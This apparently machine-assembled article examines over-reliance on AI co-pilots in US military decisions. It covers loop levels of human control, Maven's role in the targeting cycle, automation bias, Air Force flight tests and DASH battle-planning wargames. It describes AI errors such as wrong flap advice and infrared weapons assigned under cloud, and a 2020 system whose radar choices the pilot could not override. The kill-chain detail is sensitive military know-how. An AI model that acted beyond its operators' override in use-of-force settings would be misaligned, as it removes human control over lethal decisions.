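# Over-reliance on AI co-pilots in military decisions

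## AI co-pilots and human control over the use of force

An AI co-pilot is an artificial intelligence system that advises a human operator or carries out part of the operator's task, while the human stays formally in charge. The name comes from aviation, and some AI co-pilots are installed in aircraft. Others draft battle plans for a headquarters or propose targets to intelligence analysts. Co-pilots that advise are also called decision-support systems. They analyse data and recommend options, such as targets or plans, which a person accepts or rejects.

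Armed forces want AI help largely because their sensors collect more than their people can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed around the clock, and nobody watched some of the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

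Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its accuracy in the situation at hand warrants. A person who receives sound advice from an AI co-pilot day after day has less and less reason to check it, and may still not check when the advice turns bad. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use the machines rather than from the technology or its growing autonomy.

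### Three jobs under one name

Some co-pilots only give information. Murdock, a portable assistant from the California startup Beacon AI, reads data from an aircraft's avionics and passes operational information to the crew without operating the controls. In August and September 2026 it logged 20 hours over five flights aboard US Air Force KC-46A refuelling tankers, according to *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (News, 2026). The company says the crew makes all decisions. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes a similar iPad assistant that searches manuals when a warning light comes on.

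Other co-pilots recommend an action. Fighter pilots normally talk to controllers on the ground, who watch the radar and tell them where to fly. In an Air Force and Navy test in August 2025, pilots instead consulted an "air battle manager" from the company Raft AI to confirm that they were on the right path and to get faster reports of enemy aircraft nearby. The company's chief executive said that decisions that once took minutes now took seconds, but Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) also noted the risk of taking strategic judgment out of the process. At a headquarters, a co-pilot may recommend a whole course of action, which is a plan that matches forces, weapons, routes and timing to an objective. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes Air Force wargames in which software generated such plans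 and ranked them for the commander.

The remaining job for an AI co-pilot is to carry out the task while a person supervises. The US Air Force tests this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reported that in April 2026 an AI agent flew the aircraft through 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, using live infrared data, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs. A companion experiment evaluated software constraints meant to keep an autonomous agent within the operator's limits. In another X-62 project, Have Remy, pilots took off, used a tablet to hand control to the AI, and stood by to take over while it flew evasive manoeuvres against simulated missiles, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*.

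Real products cut across these divisions. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sorted the tasks of military decision-support software into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and found vendors selling single products that did two or all of these. Wording alone can also move a system from one task to another. They compare a screen that reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that reports that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The evidence may be identical, but the second version prompts the reader to consider whether this case resembles the others. An assistant that only provides information can therefore strongly influence a decision.

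### In, on and out of the loop

A system's authority is separate from the job it does, and is usually divided into three levels. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has its own names for roughly the same levels of human control in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two sets of terms. A semi-autonomous weapon (human in the loop) engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon has a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated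 it, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, because an operator chooses the target before firing.

Murdock needs no approval step because it takes no actions; the crew does everything. A system that makes recommendations keeps a human in the loop by design, as long as its recommendations have no effect until a person accepts them. The X-62 in the Have Remy flights had a human on the loop, because a pilot was watching the software fly. If the same software flew with no pilot watching, the human would be out of the loop.

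A military can change how much autonomy a system has without changing the machine. The defence company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) concludes that autonomy depends on the choice to let a system act as well as on its capacity to do so. US policy leaves that choice fairly open. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a human in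 the loop, because a person may assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate without further input.

More human control is also not always safer. Kahn gives the example of catapult launches from aircraft carriers, during which F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot stays "out of the loop" while monitoring closely, a role described above as on the loop. The example applies less well to choosing targets, because a launch obeys known physics and crews have repeated it many times, whereas an enemy hides, deceives and changes habits. Probasco and colleagues make the same distinction between predictions that rest on physical laws and predictions about what people will do.

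### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces divide it into six steps, which are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference, lists these as the steps of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the regular plan. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners have time to schedule. According to the U.S. Air Force's *ANNEX 3-60 TARGETING*, the difference between the two is the time available, not whether the target moves. This difference matters for human control because reviewers need time more than anything else.

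The clearest public example of AI in this cycle is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-assisted intelligence and targeting platform, built by Palantir. For example, a drone might film a truck-mounted missile launcher.

1. *Find.* Computer-vision models scan the drone's video, detect the truck and draw a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen.
2. *Fix.* Someone has to establish what the object is and exactly where. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The analyst reviews the machine's label and confirms or rejects it.
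3. *Track.* Sensors keep the truck in view. Language models can also take in thousands of separate detections and look for patterns over time, according to a former technology chief of the programme.
4. *Target.* An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven can also generate courses of action that cover the direction of attack and the munitions, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explained in remarks that the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* relates. A person picks the option.
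5. *Engage.* A person orders the strike, from the same screen.
6. *Assess.* The user watches the effects through the sensor feeds and judges whether the strike worked.

People still decide whether the label is right, which option to use and whether to strike, but each decision now starts from something a machine has produced. Stanley said the work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those transfers were slow, but they probably also gave people chances to notice mistakes, and a single screen requires fewer transfers.

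It is unclear whether the time saved goes into better judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, which left a lot of room for more analysis. But a commander can also use the time saved to handle more targets with fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the evidence it offers is about speed and headcount and includes no figure for how often analysts catch a wrong label.

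### Over-reliance and its opposite

A person who receives advice from a machine can follow or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Good advice wasted (under-reliance) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Error of commission (over-reliance) | Correct override |

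Two opposite tendencies lead to bad outcomes. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking and judgment. Probasco and colleagues describe untrained users who assume the system is right even when it contradicts their own judgment. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is correct, or better than one's own judgment. A crew that ignores a real missile warning after several false ones shows algorithm aversion, and may be killed as a result. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a system where it is reliable and overriding it where it is not.

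An error of commission means acting on wrong machine advice. For example, the software might label a water tanker as a missile launcher. The video shows people queuing beside it with cans, but the analyst sees the yellow box and confirms the label, and the tanker moves to the next stage of the kill chain. An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A real launcher might stand under camouflage netting at the edge of the same picture. The model draws no box around it, and the analyst, who looks from box to box, never checks that spot. The table has no obvious place for this mistake, since the machine gave no advice, but it fits if the missing box counts as advice that nothing is there. Omissions are harder to discover afterwards because they leave no approval on file to re-examine. They also arise because the software spares analysts from looking at everything,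 which is what makes it useful.

A single decision's place in the table does not show whether someone relied too much on the system, because a careful officer can have good reasons to trust it and still be unlucky. A high approval rate is also inconclusive on its own, since reviewers should approve nearly everything from an excellent system but will also do so if they have stopped reading.

In a hypothetical case, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A reviewer who approves them all responds correctly 90 times and commits ten errors of commission. A more sceptical reviewer rejects 20, including eight of the ten wrong ones and twelve right ones, and so responds correctly only 86 times. But if every approval means a strike, the sceptic has also cut the number of wrong strikes from ten to two, while missing twelve opportunities. Which reviewer a military should prefer depends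 on how serious each kind of mistake is, and a score that counts all mistakes alike will tend to favour the one who approved everything.

Reviewers also face pressure to approve from their organisations. Probasco and colleagues warn that organisations that assume the software saves time and staff will push commanders to do more with less of both. An analyst with a few seconds per target may know that the machine makes mistakes and still have no way to find them.

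The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new text describes current practice as human in the loop and describes expected future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also includes a caution about "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

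That answer settles who holds the authority, but not whether that person is still exercising judgment. Someone can open the file, see the recommendation and press the button without forming a view of the target, and still meet every definition of a human in the loop. Kahn says the phrase gives people a false sense of security. The doctrine warns about relying on AI with no human overseer, but over-reliance by an overseer is a harder case.

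## Air Force tests of AI in the cockpit

Since 2020 the US Air Force has flown AI co-pilots in a spy plane, a business jet, refuelling tankers and several fighters. The published results are mostly about whether the software worked. They include far less about whether the people aboard relied on it too much or too little, although one research programme set out to measure their trust.

### Assistants that search the manual

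Stanford University built an iPad assistant and tested it with the Air Force Test Pilot School. The assistant takes seconds to search checklists and manuals that a pilot would otherwise leaf through by hand. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

The same Stanford laboratory published an earlier assistant, *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), which connected a language model to a simulated Airbus A320neo. It shows the steps in detail, though the iPad tool may differ from it.

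1. Before the flight, the software cuts the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When the pilot asks a question or a warning goes off, the software gathers the flight data, the active warnings, the weather and the nearby runways.
3. It turns the query into numbers in the same way and picks the ten passages that match best.
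4. The language model receives those passages together with the flight data and writes a short recommendation.

Mistakes can enter at the third step, if the software picks the wrong passages, or at the fourth, if the model garbles the right ones. Either way, the pilot sees a fluent answer. Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations, which are statements the model invents, are hard to spot without a separate check. Retrieval should make them rarer, but the design relies on the pilot, as the final authority, to catch the rest. Pilots are given the assistant because they don't have time to search the manual in an emergency, and checking its answer against the manual takes just as long.

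Three professional pilots flew the simulator through two emergencies. In one, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the assistant advised landing anyway because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed airborne. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the assistant resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but they rightly add that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. A pilot who obeys without checking will usually finish sooner, whether the advice is good or bad.

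The trial with the Test Pilot School was larger. According to Beach, 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it, so the team could compare each pilot's performance in both conditions. The team measured workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed failures with confusing symptoms, and watched how they used the assistant. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and which follow-up questions they asked under pressure. The researchers left rare and cascading failures for a full-motion simulator at Stanford because they are too dangerous to stage in the air.

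Nobody outside the team can yet tell whether the assistant helped. When FlightGlobal reported on the trial in early 2026, the researchers were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper, which had apparently not appeared by early December. The team has meanwhile built a version that talks to pilots and can process images. Beach mentions no scenario in which the assistant gave wrong advice. If there was none, the trial cannot show whether pilots would catch bad advice, even if it shows that they benefit from good advice.

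A simulator study with 23 volunteer pilots accidentally produced some bad advice. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) asked the pilots to take off from the mountain airport at Telluride on a very hot day in a fully loaded Beech G36, a small propeller aircraft. Some pilots could question a language model (Claude 3 Opus, from 2024) that had access to the aircraft's manuals. The others had LISA, the researchers' own alerting system, which compared the flight with past accidents and issued alerts unprompted.

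In the first scenario, the engine partially failed, and the only sign was a slightly low tachometer reading. The right response was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80 percent of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but nine of the eleven pilots with the language model no longer consulted it. The other two asked it about the flaps. Its advice was in effect to extend them slightly, which helps most training aircraft take off but was wrong for the G36 in that heat. The advice contributed to both pilots' crashes.

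The same assistant produced both abandonment and errors of commission within one short session. Only 36 percent of the group completed the second scenario, and at least five of the nine who ignored the model were among those who failed. The comparison with LISA, whose users all completed the scenario, is weaker evidence because the researchers had built LISA themselves and modelled the scenarios on real accidents, the kind of material LISA draws on. The language model also could not give a warning unprompted.

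The wrong flap advice matched what most of the pilots already believed, because they too had learned on training aircraft. A pilot who had doubts lost them when the machine gave the same answer. Checking advice against one's own knowledge doesn't catch an error that one already believes. More recent models still make this type of mistake. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on emergency procedures in a software cockpit, found that the models departed from an aircraft's handbook where it conflicted with general flying knowledge. The models also skipped steps in some repeated runs.

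### Murdock on working aircraft

Beacon AI's assistant Murdock has moved beyond test aircraft to three KC-46A tankers in operational service. The tanker flights began during a military exercise in Florida and took place at three airfields within three weeks. A News took these figures from a company statement. The outlet's summary reports the number of flights and hours, but not how often Murdock was wrong or whether crews noticed.

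Murdock talks crews through taxi and take-off checks, helps plan routes and tracks crew fatigue, according to Segye Ilbo's *스타워즈 R2-D2 현실화?*, a Korean report based on Axios. Crews can disregard it without having to override anything. The tankers carry no weapons, but US Special Operations Command has also signed a four-year, $49.5 million contract for Murdock that covers the AC-130J, a gunship, according to deepsky294's *AI Copilots, Agentic everything platforms*. The functions deepsky294 lists are weather, routing, performance calculations and monitoring pilots' attention, none of which involves choosing targets.

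Beacon AI wants to expand what Murdock does as experience accumulates. It describes its field as both "open and closed loop" assistance, and closed-loop software normally acts on its own measurements instead of just displaying them. Gradual expansion is sensible engineering because each new function can build on evidence from the last. But crews may carry their trust over from one function to another, since a crew that has found the checklists reliable for a year has no experience with how well the next feature works.

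Other companies are automating more of the flying, partly to reduce the number of people needed. FlightGlobal reports that Merlin Labs has a contract to demonstrate the MC-130J, a special-operations transport, with a smaller crew. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a civilian demonstration flight on which Merlin's software understood instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio, but turned to the new course only after the test pilot said "Authorize". This step kept a human in the loop, but a smaller crew would have fewer people to hear the controller and notice if the software had misunderstood.

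### From the radar to the flight controls

In December 2020, a system called ARTUµ became the first AI to control equipment on a US military aircraft, a U-2 spy plane. The Air Force announced it in *AI Copilot* as the first AI to serve as a working crew member. The pilot flew and commanded the unarmed plane while ARTUµ ran the radar and searched for missile launchers in a simulated strike. Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, wrote afterwards that the pilot could not override ARTUµ's choice between using the radar to hunt for launchers and using it to protect the aircraft.

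Tests of flight control followed under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019. In August 2020 an AI agent that had won a contest against other agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five fights to none. In December 2022 agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over Edwards Air Force Base in California. They faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), while a safety pilot on board could take control. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

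The AI agents flew against a real, crewed F-16 in 2023. Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI* reports 21 test flights, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of roughly 1,900 kilometres an hour. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* records that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials would not disclose how many fights the AI won, citing national security. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the software could manoeuvre near another aircraft without a safety intervention, but almost no evidence of how well it fought.

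The safety pilots did not use the switch, but this is limited evidence of how much pilots would rely on the software in combat. The safety pilots were test pilots whose task was to watch the software. A pilot in combat would also have to attend to radios, sensors and other aircraft, and might leave the switch alone because he had not noticed a problem.

The aircraft also offers some protection. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, that software built by machine learning is hard to inspect and may respond differently to the same request. The X-62A's built-in limits let testers fly immature, poorly performing software without putting the crew at real risk. Someone who feels safe aboard may be trusting those limits more than the agent, and would need other grounds to trust the same agent in an ordinary fighter.

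In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight with a crewed F-16. Neither he nor the test pilot behind him touched the controls. The retired airline pilot Les Abend, who inferred from press coverage that the fight was a draw, called the flight grandstanding but said it served a purpose by publicly endorsing AI in air combat. One uneventful ride is weak evidence of how often the software fails, but a secretary's confidence may well affect how much his pilots think they should trust it.

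### Missile evasion, intercepts and ordinary F-16s

The Have Remy project of 2025 shows why supervising such an agent is hard. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real flight conditions would fall within the range they had practised. Aerospace America reported that at least five went on to about half a dozen live flights. A run ended when the agent dodged the simulated missile, was hit or exceeded the safety limits.

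The aircraft usually rolled or weaved as the pilots expected, but sometimes it did something they did not recognise as missile evasion. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalled an agent that tried to go left by banking right and pushing the nose over, instead of banking left and pulling. The manoeuvre lifted the crew out of their seats.

A supervisor who sees a manoeuvre like that has seconds to decide whether the software has found a better way to survive or is making a mistake. He knows from his training only that a human would not do it. Taking over every time would give up whatever advantage the machine has, but he is no longer supervising if he never intervenes. A record of how often unfamiliar manoeuvres succeeded would help him, but Have Remy was not designed to produce one. Its participants stressed that they were testing whether skills learned in simulation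 carried over to real flight (they concluded that they did), not whether the agents evaded every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios.

In the April 2026 intercepts, a programme called HAVE HEAT, the agents worked with messier information. The X-62A tracked its target by heat alone, without radar. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that live sensor data is often ambiguous, incomplete and noisy. The agent interpreted the data and flew the aircraft into position for an intercept, with a safety pilot aboard. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* describes these as practice intercepts, and the published accounts mention no use of weapons.

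A Lockheed Martin vice president said the flights showed that the company's AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that statement and a count of 27 intercepts, but not how many the agents attempted or how often the crew intervened. Without those figures, readers can't calculate a success rate. The agents may have succeeded every time or, if they made 40 attempts, failed in about a third of them.

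The companion experiment on operator-set limits, HAVE HOLIDAYS, also put another company's agent on the X-62A. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers finished ground testing for both programmes within three months. Such limits reduce the supervisor's workload, because software can enforce an altitude floor faster than a person can notice that the aircraft is about to break it. They cannot prevent a wrong decision that stays within the limits, such as following the wrong aircraft.

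The VENOM programme has since brought AI flight control to standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The modified jets began flying in June 2026 to show they were safe, and an AI agent took control in the air in July, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). Engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software. The pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent, which puts a human on the loop. A switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) describes no use of weapons in these flights.

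Valpiani, by then a general managing the work at DARPA, announced the flights as a success but also said that many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the confusion of war. A switch that works in a planned test lets the pilot take over, but knowing when to use it is harder.

### Auto-GCAS and the case for relying on a machine

Reluctance to hand over control can also kill pilots. F-16 pilots sometimes fly into the ground after losing consciousness in tight turns or becoming disoriented. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS), which has no role in firing weapons, takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it calculates that a crash is imminent.

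In 2014, the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of a plane to keep it from hitting the ground, on F-16s. *Teaming Up With AI* (Seck, 2023) reports that pilots complained of false alarms and needless pull-ups, and that some switched the system off. The technology then improved, and commanders made it mandatory. By late 2023, it had saved eleven pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. Requiring human approval would defeat the system's purpose, because an unconscious pilot cannot give approval.

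The early distrust was only partly algorithm aversion. Pilots who switched off a system that kept interrupting them were responding to a real fault, even if the protection they gave up mattered more than the annoyance. The system later improved, which made the new rules on using it defensible. Ordering pilots to leave a poor system on would have made them more dependent on it without making it more accurate.

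Auto-GCAS is also unusually easy to justify because it acts only in the last moments before a crash, it works from the aircraft's motion and the terrain, and a needless pull-up can be recognised afterwards. As with carrier catapult launches, the lesson applies poorly to targeting, where a wrong recommendation may never be discovered if nobody investigates the strike. The eleven survivors are therefore a strong argument for trusting a narrow, proven function, but they give little reason to trust AI in the cockpit generally.

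### How ACE tried to measure trust

According to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* (ACE) page, the programme aims to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust in AI. Seck describes one pilot in an early ACE experiment who kept turning off his AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would make mistakes. The programme had a practical reason to address such distrust, since developers could not learn how well a pilot and the software worked together if the pilot never let it fly.

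Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, but people fill them in after the event and may not know what they relied on. ACE researchers at the University of Iowa instead put test pilots in L-29 training jets fitted with sensors. The pilots managed a wider battle on their displays while an AI agent directed the dogfight. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the agent generated commands that a safety pilot carried out by hand. The sensors recorded physical responses, such as heart rate and sweating, as signs of whether the test pilots trusted the agent.

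Highland and Schnell, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, reported on nine pilots who flew nine combat situations. They proposed three signs of trust that a computer could follow during the flight:

- how often the pilot disengaged the autonomy;
- how much the pilot looked across to check on it;
- how hard the pilot was working mentally.

The readings agreed with the pilots' own ratings, so the method seems to have some validity. But it does not yet identify over-reliance. Highland and Schnell say future work must sort the measured trust into appropriate, excessive and insufficient trust.

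Judging whether a pilot relies too much on an AI agent requires information about the software as well as the pilot. Spending a tenth of the time checking the agent may be plenty if it makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand fights, but is reckless if it makes one in every ten. Disengagements are also ambiguous, since a pilot who often takes over may have bad software or may distrust good software. Sensors on the pilot cannot tell these cases apart without the agents' record, which officials have withheld for dogfighting.

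In a later study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the AI and their other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the AI's control of it was simulated. With the attention system running, pilots did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. More trust is good only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before, or if the system also helped them notice when the AI went wrong. Testing that would require AI agents that sometimes fail.

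### One pilot, several drones

The Air Force plans to use what it learns from these programmes in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. It has been preparing to choose designs for a second batch, according to Defense Daily. The VENOM jets are to test several AI agents at once to prepare for one pilot directing a team of drones. The Air Force intends to arm some of those drones with air-to-air missiles. DARPA describes this as a shift from operating a single aircraft to commanding a mission.

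The safeguards of the cockpit tests do not transfer easily to that arrangement. In the X-62A and the VENOM jets, the supervisor sits in the aircraft, where he can feel it bank, see what is ahead and take the controls. A pilot with drone wingmen would see symbols on a display and send orders over a data link, which an enemy may try to jam. He would also have less time for each aircraft. If he can spare a fifth of his attention for supervision, each of four drones gets only a twentieth.

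Distrust also becomes a bigger problem when one pilot supervises several drones. A fighter pilot who doubts his own aircraft's autonomy can switch it off and fly by hand, but he cannot do that for four drones at once. If one drone behaves oddly and he starts directing its every move, he has less attention for the other three and his own jet.

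## Air Force tests of AI that drafts battle plans

Air battle managers direct fighter pilots, usually from the ground, and work out which forces could deal with each new problem. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that one task may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Finding all of these takes time, and the battle manager must also consider the weather and the risk to civilians.

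Since April 2025 the Air Force has been testing whether software can do part of the work of drafting battle plans, in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and in each of the three experiments in 2025 it gave software one of them.

Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then write AI tools for the same decision and test them in short simulations, while battle managers beside them point out mistakes. At the end, the battle managers work through a similar scenario with the AI tools, and the Air Force compares the two performances.

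DASH 1 examined which actions, from attack to rescue to resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with human error.

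Some of that gain may have come from practice. The run without software came first, so by the second run the crews had already handled a similar scenario and spent days explaining their work to developers. A final run without the software would have shown how much they had improved through practice alone, but none appears in the published accounts.

### Where "400 times faster" comes from

In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the software had to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and a military team built tools that read each tasking and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The options included aircraft, satellites, Navy destroyers and Army missile-defence batteries.

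Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, said the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff generated three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a 400-fold difference in speed:

- The human staff took 960 seconds for three plans, or 320 seconds per plan.
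- The software took eight seconds for ten plans, or 0.8 seconds per plan.
- Dividing 320 by 0.8 gives 400.

The arithmetic is right, but it includes every extra plan the software produced, whether or not anyone needs it. A commander who wants a first set of options gets them in eight seconds instead of 960, or 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, sixteen-fold, and the Air Force has not published the calculation behind it.

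The 400-fold figure also leaves out the time people need to check the plans. If an officer spends one minute checking each machine-made plan, the total is about 61 seconds per plan, and the advantage over the human staff shrinks to about five-fold. (Human plans need checking too, but their writers have already thought about the parts.) Most of those 61 seconds are human review, so a headquarters that wants to go faster would be tempted to review less.

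### Equal accuracy and the infrared weapons

The U.S. Department of War's official summary, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described the software as about as accurate as humans, but Claude told reporters that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan that assigned an infrared weapon to a target in cloudy weather. Infrared weapons find their targets by heat, which cloud can hide. Such a plan might be correct in every other respect, including the aircraft, the range and the weapon's power to destroy the target.

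The two statements are compatible. Human planners make mistakes too, so software with the same error rate may still often be wrong. It also makes more mistakes in total because it produces far more plans. One company's tool gave valid recommendations only about 70 percent of the time. Ohlund said that one fix to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent, which implies that a single flaw caused around two-thirds of its errors.

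The cloud mistake probably had a similarly simple cause. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, said some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not given them weather variables, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. A battle manager would think of the weather unprompted. Software without weather data will repeat the mistake in every plan that uses an infrared weapon, so asking it for more plans doesn't help. A reviewer who knows about the gap can throw out all of those plans at once, but one who doesn't may take the agreement among 40 plans as confirmation.

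Air Force personnel disagree, at least implicitly, about how far such tools should go beyond what their users know. Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of acquiring the Air Force's battle management systems, favoured narrow uses in which operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. People could then check the machine's work, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, valued the tools for suggesting options he might not consider. If he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of a reconnaissance plane, while software might suggest a satellite and spare the crew a dangerous flight. But he also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, so he would have trouble telling a good satellite option from a useless one. The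 software adds most where its users know least, which is also where they are least able to make the checks Cropsey wanted.

### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48 percent

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action. A bomber, for example, might reach its target by several routes, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. Seven teams built software to work out such combinations, and American, Canadian and British operators took part.

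Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human planners' plans. The software took less than a minute, while the human planners typically took around 19 minutes. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, though that finding depends on how closely anyone checked the plans.

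The comparison is between the best of several machines and people in general. The Air Force has not published the other systems' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical one reached 90 percent or 50. It also has not published the score of the best human crew, which would be the natural comparison for the best machine. It is unclear how many plans the percentages cover, who judged them, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

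Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers, and people forgot or misremembered some of the material. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

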